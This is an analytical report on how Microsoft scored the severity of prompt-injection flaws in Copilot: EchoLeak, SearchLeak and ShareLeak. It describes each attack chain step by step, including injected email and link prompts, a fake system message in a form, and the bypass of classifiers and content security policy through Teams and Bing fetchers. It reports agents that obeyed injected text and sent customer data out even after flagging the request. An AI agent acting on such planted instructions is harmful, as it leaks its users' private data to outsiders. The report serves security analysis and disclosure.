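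Researchers can also count AI flaws without relying on labels. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. In the system's actor-critic design, one component proposes a classification and another reviews it. The system then matched the adversarial group to a NIST taxonomy of such attacks.

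Roughly 2,000 of the records (about 1.57 per cent) were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were conventional supply-chain flaws, and only about 670 (0.52 per cent of all the records) described adversarial attacks. These figures are estimates because AI classified the records, and the adversarial group includes attacks other than prompt injection. But the gap between 670 and 32 suggests that CWE-1427 captures only a small part of what CNAs have published about attacks on AI.

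Neither method can count flaws that never received an identifier. Some may never have reached a CNA, because many companies have no clear process for reports of AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that only 64 per cent had a disclosure channel and that 18 per cent explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

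## EchoLeak and SearchLeak: two Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws scored 9.3 and 6.5

Microsoft assigns CVE identifiers to some flaws in its hosted services, even when customers have nothing to install. Two such flaws, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, allowed prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email, calendars and files. Each let an outsider obtain data that only the victim should have been able to open. Microsoft fixed both on its own servers and reported no attacks on customers. It scored EchoLeak 9.3 in June 2025 and SearchLeak 6.5 a year later.

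Most of the 2.8-point gap comes from Microsoft's different ratings for Scope and Integrity, although the two flaws look much alike on both metrics. Only about one point arises because SearchLeak's victim had to click a link and EchoLeak's didn't.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot retrieved

Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, so parts of their description of Microsoft's filters are inference.

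The attacker sends an employee an email containing an instruction for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches for relevant messages and documents and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search picks up the attacker's email, the instruction ends up in the same prompt as the company's internal documents. The instruction tells the model to take sensitive details from that material and put them into a web address in its answer.

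Several defences should have stopped this. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the attacker worded the email as a request to its human reader and the classifier let it through. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common notation that puts the address separately, below the text. The user would still have had to click the link, so the attacker had Copilot present the address as an image, which Outlook or Teams fetches automatically when it displays an answer.

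The last obstacle was the content security policy, a list of sites from which the page may load material. The list did not include the attacker's site, but it did include a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The user's software therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the victim would have seen a broken image at most.

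Microsoft deployed the fix in May 2025 and published the record on 11 June. According to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database that reproduces the record, Microsoft rated EchoLeak as a low-complexity network attack that needs no account and no user interaction. It rated Scope as Changed, the loss of confidentiality as High and the loss of integrity as Low, with no loss of availability. The record's one-sentence description gives "AI command injection" as the cause of the leak and doesn't mention the email or the image.

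### SearchLeak: a link that contained a prompt

Dolev Taler of the security company Varonis found SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's own data. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) describes three chained weaknesses and argues that the attack needed all of them.

The chain starts with a link to the search page. The link could include a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt and ran as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore use a link to make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Unlike EchoLeak's email, this text reached the model as though the user had typed it, so marking outside documents as untrusted would not have helped.

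Once an answer was complete, Microsoft's safeguard wrapped it so that the browser would show any markup as plain text. But the browser displays an answer while Copilot is still writing it, so it had already requested the image by the time the safeguard took effect.

The final weakness closely resembles EchoLeak's use of Teams. The page's content security policy allowed images from Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Bing's search-by-image service fetches any image URL it receives. Bing's servers requested the attacker's URL, and the attacker could read the stolen text in their own server's log.

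The search ran with the victim's permissions, so the attacker could reach anything that the victim could open and Copilot could search. Taler lists the subject lines and contents of emails, meeting details, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage services. In his example, the attack copies an email's subject line, which can be useful to an attacker because some services put login codes there. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, such codes often remain valid for several minutes.

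Both flaws could expose much the same kinds of data, but SearchLeak gave the attacker more control by letting them write the question put to Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's account, EchoLeak leaked material that Copilot had gathered to answer the victim's own question, at a time the victim chose. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as High for both.

### How the vectors produce 9.3 and 6.5

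Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its own record of SearchLeak, gives a vector that begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R and ends S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. Five of the eight answers match EchoLeak's. The differences are in User Interaction, Scope and Integrity. With the version 3.1 equations, the two scores work out as follows:

```
EchoLeak
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
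ISS            = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 0.004 = 4.717
Base score     = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, rounded up to 9.3

SearchLeak
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
ISS            = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56
Impact         = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
Base score     = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5
```

Changing SearchLeak's answers to EchoLeak's one at a time shows where the gap comes from.

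| Vector | Base score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak as Microsoft scored it | 6.5 | |
| Without the click (UI:N) | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Also with Scope Changed (S:C) | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Also with a low loss of integrity (I:L), which is EchoLeak's vector | 9.3 | 0.7 |

Depending on the order of the changes, the click accounts for 1.0 to 1.2 points of the gap, Scope for 0.9 to 1.1, and Integrity for 0.6 to 0.8. If Microsoft had kept the click requirement but given SearchLeak the same Scope and Integrity values as EchoLeak, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2, which is High instead of Medium.

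Scorers can reasonably argue for either answer on Scope. Exchange and SharePoint, which hold the email and files, have their own access controls, so a leak through Copilot arguably harms something under a different security authority. But Copilot works with the user's own permissions inside Microsoft 365, which a scorer could treat as a single authority. Each argument applies equally to both flaws. Aim Security called EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", but that term refers to untrusted text causing a model to use trusted data, and is unrelated to the CVSS metric. A larger leak would not justify a different answer either, because Scope concerns whether an attack crosses an authorisation boundary, not how much damage it does (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026, *Narratives Mislead*).

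The difference between the integrity ratings is just as hard to explain. In both attacks, the attacker controlled part of what Copilot displayed, which could count as a low loss of integrity. If only changes to stored data count, both flaws should be rated None. Microsoft publishes the vector but doesn't explain how it chose the ratings.

One possible explanation is that Microsoft changed how it scores Copilot flaws between 2025 and 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) each list another Copilot flaw that leaked information and has Scope Unchanged. Three records are too few to establish a policy. But if Microsoft did change its scoring, EchoLeak would have scored at most 8.2 in 2026, and comparing its 9.3 with newer Copilot scores would be misleading.

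### Microsoft's "Critical" label

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical", although its CVSS score of 6.5 is in the Medium band. The label comes from Microsoft's own severity scale, where Critical ranks above Important, and not from the CVSS band of the same name.

EchoLeak's severity label and score agree. *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs*, Sophos' review of that month's Microsoft fixes, lists it as Critical with a score of 9.3. Some other flaws rank in opposite orders by label and by score. According to STAR Labs, Microsoft labelled CVE-2026-24299 Critical with a score of 5.3 and CVE-2026-26133 only Important with a score of 7.1. Both flaws' descriptions are too short to explain why the one with the lower score has the higher label.

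The label suggests that Microsoft considered SearchLeak more serious than its score implied, but tools that set deadlines usually rely on CVSS. *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824*, an entry on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today (2026), lists the tracker's recommended deadlines for action, which are 24 to 48 hours for a Critical flaw, a week for a High one and 30 days for a Medium one. The tracker takes the severity from the CVSS band, so it rated SearchLeak Medium at first and High once it adopted a score of 7.5 from the NVD. Microsoft's label would have put SearchLeak in the most urgent group.

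None of these deadlines applied, because the tracker has an overriding rule for flaws that the vendor says require no customer action, and it downgraded SearchLeak to "Monitor". That makes sense for patching, since Microsoft had already fixed the service, but companies also use severity to decide which flaws to investigate. Customers can follow Taler's recommendation to look for Copilot search links that contain suspicious instructions. A security team that reviews only High and Critical flaws would do this if its tool showed a score of 7.5, but not if it showed 6.5.

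### The NVD's score of 7.5 for both flaws

The NVD scored EchoLeak 7.5, lower than Microsoft's 9.3. According to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the NVD entry with its change history, the database received Microsoft's score on 11 June 2025 and added its own vector, with Scope Unchanged and no loss of integrity, on 10 July. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from August 2026, reports the same two scores and that neither vector requires user interaction. The 1.8-point difference therefore comes entirely from Scope and integrity.

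Sources disagree about whether the NVD also gave SearchLeak a 7.5. The Next Web reported that Microsoft's record and the NVD entry both showed 6.5, and that an earlier article had wrongly attributed a 7.5 to the NVD. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), from the same site as the EchoLeak copy, contradicts this. That history, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) and the vuln.today entry together give the following sequence.

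| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Microsoft reserves the identifier |
| 4 June | Microsoft publishes the record with a score of 6.5 and a required click |
| 6 June | CISA adds its SSVC ratings |
| 8 June | The NVD adds its own vector, with no user interaction, for a score of 7.5 |
| 15 June | News sites report Varonis's findings |
| 19 June | vuln.today changes its main score from 6.5 to 7.5 |

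The Next Web's mistake is understandable because an NVD entry can list the vendor's score next to the NVD's own, so 6.5 did appear on the page. Some databases also give the wrong source. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-42824*, for example, attributes the 6.5 to NIST, although the vector is Microsoft's.

The NVD gave SearchLeak and EchoLeak the same vector, although Microsoft had scored them 2.8 points apart. The NVD's vector wrongly indicated that SearchLeak needed no user interaction, when the attack can't start until the victim opens a link. The NVD analyzed the flaw a week before the news reports, when the only public description was a single sentence that didn't mention a link. However, Microsoft's vector already recorded that the attack needed user interaction. NIST's April policy had made it unusual for the NVD to add a second score like this one.

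A later listing, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), is more puzzling. It combines the 7.5 score with a new description, which attributes SearchLeak to missing authentication instead of command injection. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42824* also has the new description but keeps Microsoft's 6.5 score and the required click. Microsoft's record still has the original description and lists no revisions after its publication on 4 June.

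The new sentence also appears, word for word, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54130* (2026), an entry for a different Copilot flaw that Microsoft published on 18 June with a score of 9.8. Somebody may have mixed up the two records, but the identical wording is weak evidence of this because Microsoft seems to build these descriptions from a template that gives the flaw type, product and effect. The record for CVE-2026-42827, for instance, has the same description as SearchLeak's original. Microsoft may also have changed the text temporarily without logging a revision.

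The STAR Labs listing appears to combine the NVD's base vector with Microsoft's temporal score, so it is not evidence that Microsoft reassessed the flaw. The listing gives a temporal score of 5.7, which matches the result from Microsoft's base score (6.5 × 0.91 × 0.95, rounded up). A base score of 7.5 would give a temporal score of 6.5.

Errors like this can change what customers read about an attack. On 4 June, vuln.today's AI-written summary said SearchLeak worked when a user interacted with crafted content. After the tracker switched to the NVD's vector, the summary no longer mentioned the user. The page also gave a hypothetical scenario in which the attacker sends an email or document with hidden instructions, which is much closer to EchoLeak than to SearchLeak. The page did say that an attack with no user interaction would be unusual for this kind of Copilot flaw, and it recommended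 checking with Microsoft.

Databases also differ in which score they show for EchoLeak. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives only the NVD's score of 7.5, which is High, while Microsoft's record rates the flaw Critical.

### How often scorers disagree

Disagreements like these are common even for familiar flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each under version 3.1. Participants chose a value for every metric based on a short description of each flaw. The researchers chose common types of flaw and focused on three metrics that experienced scorers found troublesome, including User Interaction and Scope.

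Two of the flaws were forms of cross-site scripting that resemble the Copilot cases. In the reflected form, as with SearchLeak, the victim has to follow a prepared link. In the stored form, the attacker leaves a script on a website and it runs when somebody visits the page, much as EchoLeak's email took effect when somebody used Copilot normally. Under FIRST's guidance, both forms require user interaction. Among the participants, 76 per cent gave that answer for the reflected form, but only 58 per cent for the stored form. Agreement on the stored form was 0.02 on a scale where 1 means full agreement.

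Participants had even more trouble with Scope. For each of the five flaws examined, about 60 per cent chose Unchanged and 40 per cent chose Changed. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." FIRST's answer for cross-site scripting is Changed, so most participants got it wrong.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws, and 68 per cent put at least one in a different severity band. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of the full sample had never read it.

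The participants were volunteers, and none of the flaws involved a language model, so the percentages may not carry over to Copilot. They could be too optimistic, because someone outside Microsoft who scores a Copilot flaw from one sentence has far less information than the participants had. Even the participants left 67 comments about missing context for the impact metrics, compared with three for User Interaction, although most of them found the flaw descriptions clear.

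The experts in the study by Mell and colleagues compared finished vectors, but Wunder's participants had to choose the metric values themselves. Microsoft's scores for EchoLeak and SearchLeak also diverged at that step. User Interaction and Scope, the metrics on which Wunder's participants often disagreed, account for about 2.1 of the 2.8 points between the two scores.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines why the NVD and CNAs score the same flaw differently. It attributes many differences to records with too little detail and to one side knowing more than the other, so two conflicting assessments may both be correct given what each scorer knew. The study also notes that a single identifier can cover several ways to attack. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker could use either a link that the victim had to click or an image that loaded automatically.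 Microsoft scored the image attack, the more severe of the two.

Using a language model to choose the answers would not necessarily help. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 bug reports for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed a vector. With the best prompt, the models identified the correct severity band 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for always answering "Medium". Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the severity of at least 45 per cent of the reports. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. But a better model can't recover facts that a report leaves out, and the reference answers are uncertain too. In three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined closely, two published assessments of the same flaw disagreed.

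### How much harder a required click makes an attack

Microsoft had good reason to score SearchLeak below EchoLeak on exploitability. SearchLeak needs a click, so the attacker has to send a convincing message, and some recipients will ignore it. The victim may also notice a Copilot page opening and working on a request that nobody typed. CISA also judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak but not SearchLeak.

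However, CISA also rated EchoLeak's technical impact as total and SearchLeak's as partial, and the need for a click can't explain that difference. EPSS estimates are no better as evidence. In November 2026, GCVE listed a 7 per cent probability that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, while the June listings for SearchLeak gave 0.5 per cent or less. But Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months before the November listing, so there was nothing left to exploit on its servers.

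The click was also easier to obtain than most. SearchLeak's link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that block suspicious domains would probably have let it through, and an employee who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong. The attacker could send the link by email or any chat service and needed only one person with access to valuable files to click it. The victim did not have to enter a password or approve anything. CVSS 3.1 does not account for these differences. It lowers the exploitability figure by the same 27 per cent whether the victim must click a link or install a program.

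EchoLeak was less certain to work than the term "zero-click" implies, because the email had to get past the classifier and the employee had to ask a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it. An attacker might wait a long time for such a question, or send many emails on different subjects to improve the odds. Neither Reddy and Gujral nor Taler gives a success rate, so their accounts don't show which attack would have succeeded more often.

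The defence therefore justifies a gap of about one point, such as 9.3 for EchoLeak and 8.2 for SearchLeak, but not a score of 6.5. Even that gap depends on EchoLeak requiring no user interaction. FIRST counts an ordinary visit to a web page as interaction in stored cross-site scripting, and asking Copilot an ordinary question is a similar act. Applying that guidance to EchoLeak, and changing only that metric, would lower its score to 8.2 as well. CVSS 4.0 handles the distinction better by separating Passive interaction, which occurs in normal use, from Active interaction, which requires a specific, deliberate act. EchoLeak would be Passive, and SearchLeak's click on a prepared link would probably be Active.

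## ShareLeak in Copilot Studio: a public form, a 7.5 score and what it omits

EchoLeak and SearchLeak were flaws in an assistant that Microsoft designed itself. Copilot Studio is an agent platform, so Microsoft's customers decide what each agent reads and which tools it can use. In January 2026, Microsoft published a score of 7.5 for CVE-2026-21520, a prompt injection in Copilot Studio that let a stranger extract a company's customer data by filling in a form. Capsule Security, which discovered the flaw, named it ShareLeak.

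### From a form entry to an outgoing email

Capsule attacked a Copilot Studio agent that was triggered by each entry in a SharePoint form. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describes how the attacker typed instructions into a public comments field and made part of the text look like a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions. Copilot Studio added the unsanitised entry to the agent's real instructions, and the agent followed the attacker's instructions instead of its own. It searched the SharePoint lists it could access for customer data and emailed the attacker the results through Outlook. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the data included names, addresses and phone numbers.

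The fake system message makes ShareLeak more like a conventional bug than most prompt injections are. A platform can strip out text that imitates the boundary between messages, even though it can't remove every sentence a model might obey. If the attack depended on that imitation, Microsoft had a specific defect to fix, which strengthens the case for a CVE identifier.

Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive information leaving a company, did not react because the email went through an Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes independent research in which DLP policies detected a leak without blocking it. If that refers to Capsule's test, it conflicts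 with VentureBeat's account that DLP did not react.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Capsule finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
| 5 December 2025 | Microsoft confirms it |
| 30 December 2025 | Microsoft reserves the identifier |
| 15 January 2026 | Microsoft deploys the fix on its servers |
| 22 January 2026 | Microsoft publishes the CVE record |
| 15 April 2026 | Capsule publishes its technical account |

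VentureBeat advises companies to check their logs from 24 November to 15 January for signs of an attack. The flaw presumably existed before 24 November, the day Capsule found it, so a cautious company would check back to the day its agent first read form entries.

### Whether the fix failed

VentureBeat's headline can give the impression that data still leaked after Microsoft's patch, and some later reports say so directly. Claw Times, a news aggregator, wrote that the "four-month-old patch" had not fully prevented the leak. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also describes data leaving "despite patches and safety mechanisms".

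The test almost certainly took place before the fix. VentureBeat's article doesn't date the test or mention a retest after 15 January. It describes the flagged request as part of the testing in which Capsule found that nothing sanitised the form entry. CSO Online reports the same test, then says that Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule disclosed it, with no action needed from users. Capsule's announcement also calls the flaw patched, although the company would have had a commercial reason to publicise a failed patch.

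Claw Times relied on VentureBeat and CSO Online, neither of which reports a test of the fixed service. It also got the age of the patch wrong, since 15 January to 15 April is only three months. The confusion may partly come from PipeLeak, a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that Capsule disclosed the same day. That attack did work despite an earlier patch for a different flaw.

The OECD entry also treats the leak as a real incident in which somebody exploited the flaw. Capsule's demonstration extracted data, but it was a test. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* gives Microsoft's exploitation status as "Not Exploited", and CISA recorded no known exploitation either.

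None of this shows how well the fix works. Microsoft's record doesn't describe the fix, so a customer can't tell whether Microsoft separated form entries from instructions or only trained a filter to recognise Capsule's wording.

### Why Capsule called the identifier "highly unusual"

According to VentureBeat, Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE identifier to a prompt injection in an agent platform. EchoLeak already had one, with a score of 9.3, but it affected a finished assistant rather than a platform for building agents. A platform vendor can more easily blame a leak on the customer's configuration. Microsoft accepted at least part of the fault when it assigned an identifier to the Copilot Studio flaw.

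Capsule also benefited from the publicity. It launched on the day it published the flaw, with $7 million in funding and a product that checks what agents are about to do (Capsule Security, 2026). The product works with Copilot Studio. SiliconANGLE's *Capsule Security launches with $7M to secure AI agents at runtime* (2026) covered the company and its discoveries in one story. The unusual identifier was useful for the launch, but Capsule isn't the only source for the flaw, since Microsoft confirmed it, fixed it and credited Capsule.

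Capsule calls ShareLeak "critical severity" in its announcement, although a score of 7.5 is in the High band. Capsule may not be exaggerating, since STAR Labs lists "Critical" as Microsoft's own severity label for the flaw. SearchLeak has the same mismatch between label and score.

VentureBeat suggested that Microsoft's decision could either speed up or fragment the way the industry handles agent flaws. But the decision is hard to use as a precedent for persuading other vendors that prompt injections in agent platforms deserve identifiers, because the record never mentions prompt injection.

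### The record line by line

Microsoft, as the CNA, wrote the official record, the CVE Program's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Its title gives the product and the type of harm. The description adds only that an unauthenticated attacker can "view sensitive information through network attack vector", and doesn't mention the form, the agent or the email. "View" also poorly describes an attack in which the agent collects the data and sends it out.

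Microsoft's description of CVE-2026-26133, a Copilot flaw from March 2026, is more specific. It attributes the leak to "AI command injection", the same phrase Microsoft used for EchoLeak. A security team searching descriptions for that phrase would find both flaws but miss ShareLeak.

The description begins with "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", the name of CWE-200, a broad category for leaks. But Microsoft labelled the flaw CWE-77, command injection. Only that label indicates in the record that the attacker's text acted as a command. It fits the fake system message fairly well, because CWE-77 covers failure to neutralise special elements in a command. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21520* reproduces the NVD entry, which also has CWE-77. Anyone counting prompt injections by the more specific CWE-1427 would therefore miss ShareLeak.

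The record lists the affected version as a dash, with the status "affected". Microsoft gave no start or end date, so customers can't tell from the record which period to investigate. Amazon used dates as version numbers for Kiro Web, so customers could at least see when the flawed service was running. Microsoft's record links only to the company's own advisory. It was last updated on 1 April, two weeks before Capsule's account came out.

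Microsoft did add the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag, so an administrator who filters out tagged records would never see ShareLeak.

The vector begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which gives ShareLeak the highest possible exploitability. An attacker can exploit it over the network with low complexity, no account and no help from a user. The remaining metrics, S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, rate the confidentiality impact as High, but the score stays at 7.5 because Microsoft rated Scope as Unchanged and recorded no loss of integrity or availability.

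### What Zenity and Tenable did with other Copilot Studio agents

Whether those answers are right depends partly on what Copilot Studio agents can do, and two other companies had tested this before Capsule published. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a 2025 email attack. Zenity, which sells agent security, rebuilt a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had created with Copilot Studio. The agent read incoming messages, looked up information and replied without human involvement. Zenity sent it an email with an injected prompt, and the agent replied with customer records from Salesforce.

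Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft, which classified it as a critical information disclosure and fixed it within two months. Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that blocked the particular prompts Zenity had used, and warned that Copilot Studio agents were not necessarily safe. This kind of fix makes later CVE requests harder because of the CVE Program's rule on imperfect detection.

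In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, researchers built a travel-booking agent and asked it directly, without hidden instructions, for the details of reservations 23 to 25. The agent had an action called "get item", which the researchers expected to retrieve one record. The agent ran the action once for each number and returned other customers' credit card details in a single message. The researchers also got it to book a trip for $0, so the attack changed data as well as exposing it.

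Microsoft could reasonably treat Tenable's result as a mistake by the agent's builder. The agent had access to every reservation, and nothing outside the model checked whether the person asking was allowed to see them or whether the price was right. A conventional booking system would enforce both rules in code. But in ShareLeak, the platform itself mixed the form entry with the agent's instructions, and a customer could not have prevented that by writing better instructions.

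Readers have good reasons to be sceptical of such demonstrations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) opens its discussion of Zenity's report by expressing an instinctive suspicion of security researchers, on the grounds that so many of their reports are overhyped. Zenity, Tenable and Capsule all sell security products. They attacked agents in tests, and a successful test doesn't show how many companies run agents with the same access.

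But the same article called Zenity's findings "sobering reading", and Zenity's choice of agent answers part of the objection. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that the design came from McKinsey and that Microsoft had promoted it on YouTube as an example for businesses to follow. Zenity therefore did not have to invent an unusually careless configuration. An agent that takes messages from strangers, reads a customer database and sends replies is an ordinary customer-service agent.

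### Rescoring Scope and Integrity

Changing only the Scope and Integrity answers in Microsoft's vector gives the following CVSS 3.1 base scores.

| | No loss of integrity | Low loss | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope Unchanged | 7.5 (as published) | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Scope Changed | 8.6 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The exploitability figure is 3.887 throughout. The calculations for the published score and the two ends of the bottom row are:

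```
As published
Impact     = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

Scope Changed, no loss of integrity
Impact     = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.993
Base score = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, rounded up to 8.6

Scope Changed, high loss of integrity
ISS        = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 1) = 0.8064
Impact     = 7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)^15 = 5.758
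Base score = 1.08 × (5.758 + 3.887) = 10.416, capped at 10.0
```

Microsoft can defend the Scope rating of Unchanged with the single-authority argument that also applied to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The owner had authorised the agent to use both SharePoint and Outlook, and the attacker didn't break into either.

However, a stranger filling in a form has no right to read the customer list, and the flaw in Copilot Studio let the stranger bypass SharePoint's access controls. The case for rating Scope as Changed is even stronger when an agent reads data held by another company. Zenity's agent retrieved its records from Salesforce, which has its own access controls. Copilot Studio agents can have both a SharePoint trigger and a Salesforce connection, and a base score should reflect a reasonable worst case.

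Another of Microsoft's scores also makes ShareLeak's Unchanged rating harder to explain. On the day ShareLeak's record appeared, Microsoft published CVE-2026-24307, an information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and scored it 9.3. No combination of CVSS 3.1 answers with Scope Unchanged produces 9.3, so if Microsoft used version 3.1, as it did for ShareLeak, it must have rated Scope as Changed. The record's one-sentence description attributes the flaw to improper input validation and doesn't explain why the two products were treated differently. If Microsoft did become stricter about Scope for Copilot flaws after EchoLeak, it apparently had not done so consistently by January 2026.

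Outsiders have disputed Microsoft's Scope ratings for conventional software too. Zero Day Initiative's *The January 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) examines a Windows flaw that lets an attacker move to a more privileged protected level. Microsoft scored it 6.7, but the reviewer considered this move a change of Scope, which would raise the score to 8.2.

Integrity is harder to judge. Microsoft interprets the attack as obtaining data and altering nothing. The email only carried the data out, so a scorer who has already rated the leak as High might be counting the same harm twice by also recording a loss of integrity. As far as the published accounts show, Capsule's demonstration changed no customer records.

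But the attacker also made the agent use a real company account to send a message that the agent's owner never intended. Recipients normally trust that such a message comes from the company. That supports a Low integrity rating, because the attacker affected what the company's system produced without gaining control over its stored data. The same reasoning applies to EchoLeak, where Microsoft did record a low integrity loss.

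A High rating would require an agent that can make serious changes. An agent like Tenable's, which can create bookings, might qualify if a form entry could trigger it. However, if scorers always assumed the most powerful agent a customer could build, almost any prompt injection in an agent platform would score 10.0, and the scores would no longer help anyone compare flaws.

On balance, 8.6 is easier to justify than 7.5, and 9.3 is defensible if the unauthorised email counts as a separate harm. A score of 10.0 goes beyond what Capsule demonstrated. Microsoft's 7.5 is the lowest score in the table, but it is the maximum for a flaw that only leaks data when Scope is Unchanged.

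### The 6.5 and the 9.3 inside the published vector

Microsoft's full vector includes temporal metrics (E:U/RL:O/RC:C) and environmental metrics (CR:H/IR:L/AR:L) in addition to the eight base metrics. These can be used to calculate several other scores for the same flaw.

The temporal metrics are set to unproven exploit code, an official fix and a confirmed report, which reduce the score from 7.5 to 6.5 (7.5 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1, rounded up). STAR Labs lists this temporal score, which would put the flaw in the Medium band. Part of the reduction is now out of date, because Capsule demonstrated the attack and published its account after Microsoft last updated the record. Changing exploit maturity to proof-of-concept would raise the score to 6.7.

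The "official fix" answer also fits a model-based defence poorly. CVSS 3.1 reserves it for a complete solution from the vendor, but a better classifier only lowers the attacker's chance of success. If Microsoft had fixed ShareLeak with a better classifier, a strict scorer might choose "temporary fix". That would raise the factor only from 0.95 to 0.96 and the original temporal score from 6.5 to 6.6.

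The environmental answers have a much larger effect. CR:H gives confidentiality a weight of 1.5, while IR:L and AR:L give integrity and availability weights of 0.5. With those weights, the calculation becomes:

```
Modified ISS    = 1 − [(1 − 1.5 × 0.56) × (1 − 0.5 × 0) × (1 − 0.5 × 0)] = 0.84
Modified impact = 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.393
Score before temporal factors = 5.393 + 3.887 = 9.280, rounded up to 9.3
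Score after temporal factors  = 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.040, rounded up to 8.1
```

Microsoft's own weights therefore give ShareLeak a Critical score of 9.3, matching EchoLeak's base score. Temporal factors then lower it to 8.1. The weights also make the dispute over integrity less important because, with Scope Unchanged and no temporal factors, a low loss of integrity would raise the score only from 9.3 to 9.4, and a high loss would raise it to 9.6.

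Most readers won't see any of this. The record's score field contains 7.5, and STAR Labs' copy of the vector ends after the temporal metrics. To see the rest, a customer would have to open the original record, notice the last three values in the vector and enter them into a CVSS calculator.

It is unclear what Microsoft meant by the weights. FIRST leaves environmental metrics to the organisation that runs the software, which for a hosted service is arguably Microsoft. But the data belongs to Microsoft's customers, who know better how much a leak would hurt them. Microsoft may use the same weights for flaws it classifies as information disclosure. In that case, the 9.3 would come from a template and be weak evidence of how Microsoft judged ShareLeak.

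### One flaw in differently built agents

Environmental metrics are more useful when the agent's owner sets them. The owner can see what the agent reads, whom it can email and who can submit a form, which Microsoft's single score can't account for. The table below applies these metrics to hypothetical agents that share ShareLeak's flaw. Each score starts from Microsoft's base vector, with equal weights and no temporal factors.

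| The owner's agent | Changed answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a customer list and can email anyone | None | 7.5 |
| Reads a list whose exposure would be especially damaging | High confidentiality weight | 9.3 |
| Also reads customer data held in Salesforce | Scope Changed | 8.6 |
| Can also rewrite the customer records | High loss of integrity | 9.1 |
| Accepts forms only from people with an account | Low privileges required | 6.5 |
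| Accepts forms only from account holders, and an employee approves each email | Low privileges and user interaction required | 5.7 |
| Reads only information of little sensitivity | Low loss of confidentiality | 5.3 |
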